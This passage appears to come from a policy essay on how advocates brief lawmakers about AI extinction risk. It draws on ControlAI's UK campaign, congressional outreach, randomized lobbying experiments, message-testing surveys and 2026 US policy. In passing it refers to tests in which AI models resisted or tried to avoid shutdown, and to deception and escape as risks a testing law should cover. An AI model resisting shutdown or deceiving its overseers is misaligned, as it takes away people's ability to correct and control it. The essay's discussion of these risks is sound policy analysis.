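ControlAI first asks lawmakers to sign a short statement. Later steps include asking a minister a question, speaking in a debate and proposing an amendment, all of which a single backbencher can do. An adviser asking for a change in the law also needs to know which parts she could give up. García Martínez compares insisting on minor details to losing a building permit over a particular windowsill. The think-tank staff who let an official trade away the power to block unsafe models made the opposite mistake, because they never told the official which parts were essential.

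At the end of a meeting, she asks whether a colleague might be interested, and requests an introduction if that person is hard to reach. She doesn't trust compliments, because parliamentarians are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time. Instead, she counts actions, such as an introduction, an offer to sponsor an event or a public statement.

Her second account hints that ControlAI put breadth ahead of depth. Of just over 150 meetings, 140 were first briefings, so few were return visits. That makes sense for a group that wants as many lawmakers as possible to have heard of the problem. A group trying to pass a particular bill would probably need to see the same people more often.

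### An earlier attempt in Washington

In May and June 2023, Akash, an advocate working with the Center for AI Safety, held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff. He and hath discuss the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Akash had asked 10 to 20 AI governance specialists for advice. Most had never talked to congressional staff, and one prominent specialist explicitly told him not to.

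Akash found that staffers were busy and grateful for someone to answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is. He had expected people to laugh at extinction as science fiction. When the extinction statement he had helped to draft came out partway through his trip, he used it to introduce himself, much as García Martínez did later. He described his subject as "global security risks from advanced AI", then paused for questions, often about deepfakes or how to regulate without losing to China.

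Many staffers seemed worried about extinction and were glad that someone else was dealing with it, but only about one office in ten was thinking of introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Many asked whether he had a draft bill, but all he had was a written submission of more than 20 pages. A one-page summary and a short draft bill would have been more useful. He counted about four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction and could help with legislation, and he thought finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

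He had openly mentioned loss of control and superintelligence, but as part of a longer list of dangers and rarely as his main point. Looking back, he said he would emphasise them more. His experience is weak evidence about which message works, because he mostly tried one, during an unusual few months when ChatGPT was new and Congress had no settled opinions about AI.

ControlAI later took its blunter approach to Washington, where it says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 on extinction and the need for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Another organisation that talked to congressional staff found that raising a ban or a pause tended to end the meeting quickly. The two experiences may differ because of timing or the presenters, or because ControlAI counts the meetings it held and not how they ended.

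### How much do ControlAI's results prove?

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had publicly backed the campaign. ControlAI's later *2025 Impact report* claims a coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers and two debates in the House of Lords. Andrea (2026), summarising the report that March, says about one in two briefed UK lawmakers go on to support the campaign.

When ControlAI first showed its statement to some staffers and MPs, they told García Martínez, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." More than 100 people have since signed it. An organisation that avoids the word because it assumes no politician will accept it should reconsider.

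But signing the statement commits an MP to less than the headline figure suggests. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The word "extinction" appears only there, so an MP can sign without saying whether she agrees with them. The statement directly asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation. For a Labour MP, signing partly meant supporting her own party's policy. The statement doesn't mention the ban that ControlAI wants, so signatures aren't evidence of support for one. A briefer collecting them should mention the goal of a ban in the meeting.

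All the figures come from ControlAI or its allies and describe lawmakers who had agreed to a meeting. Lawmakers who ignored every email don't count as failures, though the subject may have put some of them off. The most careful outside assessment, lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, isn't independent either. It comes from members of Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and they declare the conflict of interest. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster, and calculate that 48.5% of lawmakers who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. The 125 were about 9% of all British parliamentarians, including those in the devolved legislatures.

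They also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI has recruited considerably faster, with about three staff doing the briefings. It compares less well with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign. Big Ask persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which takes little commitment, but Britain passed the Climate Change Act within three and a half years of the campaign's launch. Big Ask had more than 100 staff, a coalition of other charities and some 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

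In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, drafted it with the organisation's help. When lgonza's assessment appeared, this was the closest ControlAI had come to a law, and the House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment.

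Nobody knows how many of these lawmakers would have signed after a milder briefing, because none of them received one. Some signed without any meeting, so asking alone has an effect too. The rise from one in three to one in two may have had other causes. García Martínez says that recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, because they introduced colleagues and made signing seem less risky. She also credits constituents' emails and the growing visibility of harms such as deepfakes. One LessWrong reader warned that if lawmakers who know little about AI can change their position after 45 minutes with a campaigner, an industry lobbyist with more to offer may be able to change it back.

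### What happens when chance decides who gets briefed

Political scientists have tested briefings more rigorously, though not on AI. Adam Zelizer describes his experiments in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in an unnamed southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators. For each legislator, he picked four of the bills at random, handed over about a page of research and discussed the bills for around 15 minutes. He then checked which bills the legislators cosponsored.

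Lawmakers who accept a briefing, or whom an organisation chooses to brief, may already be more sympathetic than the rest, and ControlAI's figures don't account for this. Zelizer avoided the problem by comparing legislators who had heard about a bill with similar legislators who hadn't, with chance alone deciding who was in each group. He found that briefing 20 legislators won about one cosponsor who would not otherwise have supported the bill. This result isn't directly comparable with ControlAI's one in three, which counts every briefed lawmaker who signed, including any who would have done so anyway.

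In 2016 Zelizer went back to find out whether the effect spread. Legislators there shared offices in pairs, and their assistants talked all day in a common room. Because he chose at random whom to brief, it was also random whose office-mate had been briefed. For every five legislators whom a briefing persuaded directly, about three more backed a bill because of a colleague. This finding makes García Martínez's account of something similar in Parliament more believable. Zelizer warned, however, that the bills were obscure and uncontroversial, and that colleagues would probably have much less influence on a prominent or disputed issue. His warning may apply to a ban on superintelligence, which is certainly disputed, even though AI was unfamiliar to most of the parliamentarians García Martínez met.

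Zelizer's doctoral thesis, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), reports that information had most influence on bills that legislators were already inclined to support. This suggests that a briefing is better at turning mild sympathy into public support than at converting an opponent. The thesis also reports that legislators seemed to respond to repeated messages, which supports García Martínez's persistence and is a reason to follow up after a first meeting.

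In four later experiments, reported in *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. Zelizer had done his earlier briefings as an intern for the legislators' own group, so legislators may have trusted him more than they would trust an outside advocate. If so, an organisation might do better to brief a respected legislator's staff thoroughly and let them explain the issue to colleagues.

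ControlAI or a more cautious group could run a similar test on AI. The group could ask every lawmaker who accepts a meeting for the same thing, such as support for compulsory testing, and randomly choose whether the briefer mentions extinction or only cyberattacks and weapons. It could then compare signatures, and a year later, speeches and votes. With 70 lawmakers in each group, even a difference between one in three and one in two would barely be statistically significant, so several organisations would probably have to combine their meetings.

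## What experiments show about severe and moderate messages

Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing how officials respond to AI messages that mention extinction and to ones that don't. Researchers have tested AI messages on legislators without mentioning extinction, and have tested extinction messages on members of the public.

The experiments have also measured different things. A message can win someone's attention, change what they believe, increase their support for a policy or get them to act, and it can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A claim that warning about extinction "doesn't work" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the four the warning failed to do, and with whom.

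### Getting a legislator's attention

The experiment on AI messages that comes closest to a government audience took place in late 2021. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly sent each office one of six versions. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only gave background on the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics. One story was about rivalry with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

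Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff call the two equally effective because the difference is small. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition among legislators of both parties. The 28% and 34% are relative increases, so the absolute change may be small. For example, if 5% of the control offices had responded, a 34% increase would bring the figure to just under 7%.

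"Engagement" here meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar that December. In many offices an aide probably clicked the link. Schiff and Schiff therefore measured attention and did not ask what anyone thought of AI afterwards. None of the emails was about extinction, and they went out a year before ChatGPT appeared.

The result is still useful to an adviser who worries that a single case will look less serious than a fact sheet, because the story did at least as well. A true account of one AI system resisting shutdown in a test might work as well for explaining loss of control, though nobody has tested this. The emails worked best on legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Legislatures with more staff and money also engaged more, so an organisation that relies on email will tend to miss the legislatures with the least access to information.

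A message can also attract attention without prompting action. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports that researchers found outrage helped petitions spread on social media but did not bring them more signatures. Similarly, an alarming subject line might get many legislative aides to open an email but few to pass it on.

### Changing what people believe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested messages about extinction. They recruited 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British, for three online experiments between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten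 real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That change is small, but people saw only five headlines. In the third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance.

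Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. In the first experiment, people who read existential headlines became slightly more worried about those harms, and also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. One result in the second experiment suggested distraction, as these readers thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. The drop was 0.42 points out of ten and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

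The article's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results support, since they show no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present ones. Participants in the experiments could also give every danger a high score, whereas an official with twelve inspectors has to decide where to send them. So the experiments weaken the claim that extinction talk serves the industry by drawing attention away from present harms, but they don't settle whether that claim is true of governments.

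Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones but, oddly, rated the impact of the two as about equal if they happened. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room above misinformation and job loss, or perhaps many people who read about existential risk don't picture everybody dead. An adviser who uses the word "existential" can't assume that the listener will picture that.

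Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied whether an hour-long event changed its audience's views on AI risk. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies went largely unimpeded.

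Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

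These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they arrived with a median estimate of 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though they were not asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. No comparison group heard a milder talk. Some attendees may have felt obliged to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the survey's researchers. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if some of them left because the argument annoyed them, the results overstate how well it was received. Still, the survey suggests that a blunt case, with objections heard, needn't repel newcomers who are curious enough to turn up. A legislator who accepts a briefing is in roughly that position, but a committee's technical specialist may be more like the ten experts.

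How vivid a message is may matter separately from how severe it is. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI risk. Every story increased concern, but stories with an identifiable victim increased it more than those that relied on statistics. A message about human extinction has no identifiable victim unless the writer adds one. Someone briefing an official on loss of control could describe one hospital where staff can't stop an AI system from cutting the power, then explain how the same failure could spread.

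How people picture AI also affects which warnings make sense to them. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments on 7,867 American adults from July 2022 to March 2023. All the frames concerned AI and its bias, so the experiments can't show how people respond to a warning about extinction. But in a pilot with 250 people, a one-sentence definition of AI as a process for finding patterns in data improved people's understanding. The two best definitions also made them focus less on AI as something sentient.

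That definition would help with an official who imagines an angry robot, but on its own it may leave her wondering how a process for finding patterns could resist being switched off. An adviser who wants to discuss loss of control would need to add García Martínez's point that AI is "grown, not built".

### Which messages people say would make them act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discouraging result for campaigns about extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. People said messages about jobs would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Messages about children came second, weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality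 and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last.

In the paper's detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The claim in the paper's summary that it performed worst "across all demographics" is therefore slightly too strong.

Trippenbach and colleagues used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff, which shows people a few options at a time and asks them to pick the strongest and the weakest. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random. When asked to rate messages one by one, many people give everything a high rating. Best-worst scaling avoids this by making them choose between messages.

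The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people pick it as the weakest from the number of times they pick it as the strongest, then divide the result by the number of times they see it. In an example with invented figures, 1,000 people each see the same four messages once. A separate experiment measures how many people write to their representative after reading each message alone, and finds that 10% write after reading no message.

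| Message | Picked as strongest | Picked as weakest | Score | Wrote after reading it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 400 | 100 | +0.30 | 25% |
| Children | 350 | 150 | +0.20 | 24% |
| Weapons | 150 | 250 | −0.10 | 22% |
| Extinction | 100 | 500 | −0.40 | 20% |

The extinction message scores (100 − 500) ÷ 1,000, or −0.40, and finishes last by a wide margin. Yet it doubles the share of people who write, from 10% to 20%, and is only five percentage points behind the winner. The four scores add up to zero because every person picks one strongest and one weakest message, so some messages must score below zero even if all of them work. A message can also win easily when none of the four works.

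Best-worst scaling is a sensible way to choose a single message for a leaflet. It can't show that mentioning extinction has no effect or does damage, because it has no control group that saw no message. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they did anything.

Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, in which a person says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average well below zero. The other two averaged almost exactly zero. Better messages about extinction might also have raised that theme's average, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the choice of theme mattered more than the way they presented it.

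The Seismic test also compares different topics, but an adviser often has to choose between two ways of describing the same topic. Someone who cares more about her job than about a runaway AI system might still prefer a frank warning about that system to a vague one, and the test doesn't show whether she would.

A British trial seems to have had a similar result. Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, tested how 3,467 British adults responded to different AI harms and published the results in March 2026. According to a second-hand account by a campaigner, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative to the strongest harm, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the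 participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is firmer evidence of action than a stated preference, but the account doesn't include a breakdown of signatures by harm.

Social Change Lab had itself warned that messages which work in a controlled setting might fail to mobilise anyone outside it. The warning appears in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its proposal on the website Manifund for funding experiments of this kind. Messages about jobs may be an example. They did best in the Seismic test, and 57% of people in Seismic's earlier survey of five countries were worried about AI's effect on jobs. But in focus groups, people rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

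The same campaigner also claims that Seismic found public concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach, who works at Seismic, and his colleagues describe concern as steady, with around 60% of people worried in various polls, including Seismic's own survey from June 2025. A two-year fall would therefore have to come from comparing that survey with an earlier poll. Different questions, countries or answer options could explain much of the gap.

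"Steady" is a loose description too, since it rests on several polls that may have used different questions. But a policy organisation shouldn't tell a minister that worry about loss of control has halved unless it can name two polls that used the same question with similar groups of people. The discrepancy is also a reason to check the figure of 14 against Social Change Lab's own report before quoting it.

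### Why extinction might leave people cold

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the low ranking. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and lead them to defend their existing beliefs. On this account, a person who reads that AI may kill everyone looks for a reason to dismiss the warning and carries on as before.

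Second, people underestimate compound growth. Something that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year, and most people would guess far less. So a forecast in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones can feel unrealistic even to someone who follows each step.

The third is the self-reference effect. People engage with information more easily and remember it better when they can relate it to their own lives. A parent can imagine a chatbot harming a lonely teenager, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues point to Google searches for "AI suicide", which jumped in August 2025 after news reports on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The Bletchley Park summit had barely affected searches for "AI extinction". The researchers accept that search data are volatile and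 don't predict lasting political involvement.

They also admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate when the subject is AI. The fear-of-death explanation looks the weakest of the three. If people defended themselves against talk of extinction, Hoes and Gilardi's readers and Soares's audience would probably have resisted it, but on average both groups' views moved towards the warning. They may have accepted it and put it out of their minds the next day, but neither team reported a follow-up to check.

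Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract to its viewers, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and some of whom remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is plausible, but it counts against their first explanation, because the film also reminded people starkly of death. If it succeeded because viewers could picture what it showed, the main obstacle for AI may be that people can't picture the danger, which an adviser can address without leaving out extinction.

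### How far the results carry over to officials

Seismic and Social Change Lab studied what would turn worried citizens into active ones. Policy organisations usually want officials to support a particular measure, but the experiments provide the least evidence about that. Hoes and Gilardi asked people about AI policies and invited them to sign a petition, but their article reports only beliefs about what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter. At Harvard, 96% of the matched audience agreed after the talk that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but 93% had agreed beforehand. People can also agree with that statement without supporting a testing law.

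Officials also encounter these messages under different conditions than survey participants do. A participant reads a few lines alone, for a small payment, and moves on. An official can ask what the evidence is, and may have a colleague whose job is to find out. Some officials deal with mass death every day, in pandemic planning or nuclear policy, so what makes members of the public turn away from the subject may affect them differently. But officials face consequences for agreeing publicly that anonymous participants don't.

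These differences have opposing effects, so the public results can't reliably show even whether officials would respond better or worse to a severe message. The one in three lawmakers who backed ControlAI after a briefing signed a statement containing the word "extinction", so a word that ranks last with the public can evidently still be used in Parliament.

Public opinion matters to officials indirectly. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters care little about an issue, institutions and well-connected interests settle it. A legislator who privately fears losing control of AI will find it hard to defy a lobby if no constituent has written to her about that risk. If messages about children and jobs produce more letters, they may strengthen her position more than a campaign on extinction would.

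However, the letters would ask for other things. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to independent audits, compulsory pre-release testing and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that it could instead lead to age limits or parental controls. Somebody still has to explain to the legislator why a testing law should cover deception and escape as well as harm to children. An organisation can lead with children in its public campaign and with loss of control in its briefings, as long as neither audience would be surprised to hear what the organisation had told the other.

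### The trial nobody has run

The think-tank staff proposing the testing law could help to settle the question. They would write a two-page note for officials that describes a test in which an AI model tried to avoid shutdown, reports how far experts disagree about the danger, and recommends the law. Each official would randomly receive one of two endings. In the moderate version, a system outside its developer's control "could do serious and lasting damage"; in the severe version, it "could kill everyone".

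These two endings differ in tone, but the second also names an outcome that the first leaves out. A third version could separate the effects of tone and content by naming extinction calmly, alongside the staff's 10% estimate and the fact that many experts disagree with it. If officials reject the blunt ending but accept this one, the problem is the tone, whereas if they reject both, the problem is the claim about extinction.

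The staff should measure all four outcomes. They could measure attention by counting the officials who agree to a meeting. A month later, a university could ask the officials how likely and how severe they think a loss of control would be. It could also test policy support by asking them to choose between a law that only requires companies to report their test results and one that also lets a regulator block a release. Action would take longer to appear, so the staff would have to look for amendments, speeches and votes over the following year.

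People who favour restraint would expect the severe note to lead to fewer meetings, while those who favour candour would expect the officials who read it to refuse to give up the power to block a release when a company offers a deal. Both could be right, in which case an organisation would have to decide whether it needed more meetings or firmer supporters.

An email trial on the scale of Schiff and Schiff's could detect small differences in response rates. With about 3,650 offices in each of two groups, and 5% of one group responding, it would have a good chance of detecting a rise to 6.5% in the other. A trial of meetings would be harder, because one organisation can brief so few officials. If a third of officials signed in one group and 40% in the other, the trial would need about 800 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

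Officials also talk to each other. According to the Niskanen Center, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so someone who received the moderate note might hear about extinction from a colleague. The staff could reduce this by giving everyone in the same office or on the same committee the same version.

Ethics is a harder problem, because an organisation that believes officials are entitled to know its main worry can't comfortably hide it from half of them for a year. It could instead give every official the same complete note, but put the sentence about extinction in the first paragraph for some and on the second page for others. The difference between the groups would probably be smaller, so the trial would need more officials. But none of them could fairly complain about what the note left out, and staff would learn whether the sentence's position matters, which they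 need to know every time they write a note.

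## Adapting the message to parties and governments

Think-tank staff who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% usually need the support of more than one official. The AI testing law they want may depend on a Republican who worries about China, a Democrat who distrusts technology companies and a White House adviser who dislikes regulation. They can reasonably open each conversation differently, but contradictions between the versions cause problems, because aides forward notes, hearings have transcripts, and opponents of the law will look for inconsistencies.

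### Advisers with a record

In 2023, an adviser could often choose the frame for a politician who didn't yet have one. According to Anton Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), politicians knew they didn't understand AI, and safety advocates offered them a clear explanation and a warning. The advocates talked to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big technology companies.

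Leicht thought that both advantages had gone. Politicians had learned something about AI and believed they knew more than they did, so they had less use for advisers who could explain it. They also associated AI safety with the Biden administration. A Republican who heard a new argument for testing would wonder whether Democrats had wanted the same thing a year earlier. An aide could also find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill.

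A reader replying to Leicht saw a parallel in the 1950s American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who wanted a ban relied on their expertise, equally qualified scientists disagreed with them, and the public came to doubt that either group was objective. An adviser in that position does better to say what she wants and show her evidence than to claim she is only explaining the science.

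Leicht thought that relabelling AI safety as AI security wouldn't help much. He imagined a head of AI safety returning to Congress as a head of AI security, with the same worries about loss of control and the same proposal to restrict models that anyone can download. Somebody would ask what had changed, and the answer couldn't be that "security sounds great to Republicans". He wanted organisations to change their agenda before their name, and asked which of their 2023 recommendations they were willing to give up. Adding export controls and secure data centres to those recommendations hadn't worked.

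This advice is sound for labels but harder to follow for the agenda. If staff believe a regulator must be able to block unsafe models, dropping that demand would leave them with a consistent platform they don't believe in. To stay honest, they can either drop only the demands they no longer think necessary or explain that they are settling for less.

Leicht also warned against quick wins with awkward allies, such as environmentalists opposing data centres. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on about 45 data-centre measures in the November 2026 midterms and passed around 33 restrictive ones. The voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. An organisation that cited those results to a legislator as support for banning superintelligence could easily be caught misrepresenting them.

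### What members of Congress say about AGI

In January 2026, the LessWrong user zroe1 tried to establish where every member of Congress stood on AI (*What Washington Says About AGI*, 2026). zroe1 had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how far competition with China shaped their views. zroe1 plotted the scores against a measure of each member's ideology.

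Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, so zroe1 left them off the charts. Among the rest, ideology had no obvious connection with whether a member took AGI seriously. The post names 21 members who take it seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders.

Republicans and Democrats differ in what they fear. Going by zroe1's descriptions, six of the ten Republicans were mainly or only worried about losing a race with China, compared with one of the ten Democrats. Most of the members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats, although zroe1 admits that this chart "looks mostly like noise". Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, thought even a one-in-a-thousand chance of humanity's end was too high to ignore. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if China got ahead, "all other risks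 will seem tame by comparison". The staff could give Beyer their 10% estimate straight away, but they would first have to explain to Mace how an American company that lost control of its own system could hurt America.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has already made that kind of argument within his party. He called for investment in control systems and in research on what happens inside AI models, and pointed out that both were in President Trump's AI action plan. An adviser could quote him to his colleagues.

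The scoring may exaggerate the difference between the parties. GPT-4o's instructions described existential risk as a risk "to humanity -- not just the US", which separates it from fear of China. But a Republican who describes a runaway AI system as a threat to national security might score lower than a Democrat who describes the same worry as a threat to humanity. Some of the labels also look generous. *What Washington Says About AGI* quotes Eric Burlison saying only that AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who have never thought about AGI would also say. zroe1 checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but spot-checked only some of the scores and calls them noisy.

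What members say about AI risk can also change. Ted Lieu signed the extinction statement in 2023. Later, as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, he said that being scared of advanced models wasn't enough to legislate on, and that he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". The remark appears in excerpts from a Politico article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. zroe1 counts him among the members who worry about safety, and quotes him as saying that AI could "destroy the world, literally". An explanation of how a model might escape and which clause in the bill would stop it would be more useful to someone like Lieu than another warning.

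### How an AI bill becomes partisan

Leicht noted that both parties will quietly pass an obscure measure if it does neither of them much political harm, but he thought AI safety had become too politically damaging for that. State legislatures were still passing such measures before ChatGPT. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022. They invited 7,355 legislators to take the survey in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part (about 2%).

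Democrats and Republicans agreed more about the problem than about the remedy. Some 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. They also disagreed about particular uses of AI. For example, 65% of Democrats thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with only 29% of Republicans. An organisation that adds military examples to make its case sound serious may therefore gain support among Democrats but lose it among Republicans.

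One case study is a 2019 Idaho bill on software that assesses whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. Supporters first warned of racial bias. When opponents disputed that, the Republican sponsor emphasised transparency instead, and the legislature eventually passed the bill unanimously, without its original requirement to show that the software was free from bias. The bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if courts released more people, had helped draft the bill.

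In Illinois, both parties accepted a 2019 rule that employers must tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews and get their consent. In 2021, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed along party lines, but its 2022 law restricting facial recognition had some Republican support. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, and six academics gave evidence for it, while none had given evidence on insurance.

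Jacobson and her colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", attaching a new issue to whichever established policy area offers the least party conflict. The obvious way to do this with the testing law is to call it a transparency measure. That might work, but Idaho shows the risk. Legislators who thought they were agreeing only to published test results may feel misled when they find that a regulator could also block a release. Jacobson and her colleagues suspect that some early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted a light rule to head off a heavier one and Democrats accepted it as a first step.

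None of the four cases concerned catastrophic risk, and the study covers only bills that passed, so it can't show how often party conflict stopped a bill. It also describes a period when neither party had a settled view of AI. Legislators of both parties were then about equally willing to hear academics on the ethical and security questions AI raises. If Leicht is right, they would now check who the academics are before listening to them.

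### "Super intelligence" as official language

At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the bluntest question about the worst case. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, he asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". zroe1 hadn't listed him among the members who take AGI seriously. Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, told the lawmakers that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Mark Beall, a co-author of Gladstone's report on extinction-level threats, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected key national security concerns. Beall's warning may have been useful to others in the room, but it didn't answer Crane's question.

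In September the White House rebranded AI as "Super Intelligence", the most extreme-sounding term in the field. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

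For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, so it covers America.gov, a federal website launched that day to answer questions about government services. Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase already had a technical meaning, which a website's chatbot doesn't fit.

Trump and six technology executives also signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" that day. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, companies are to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and make sure that AI systems don't break into other systems unintentionally. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are to check the controls. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police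 yourselves." All of these commitments are voluntary, whereas California attaches legal duties to its drier phrase, "catastrophic risk".

The two sides also named the new US-China dialogue differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on the term, but Beijing's own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The talks continued despite this disagreement. Before a further summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement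 in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

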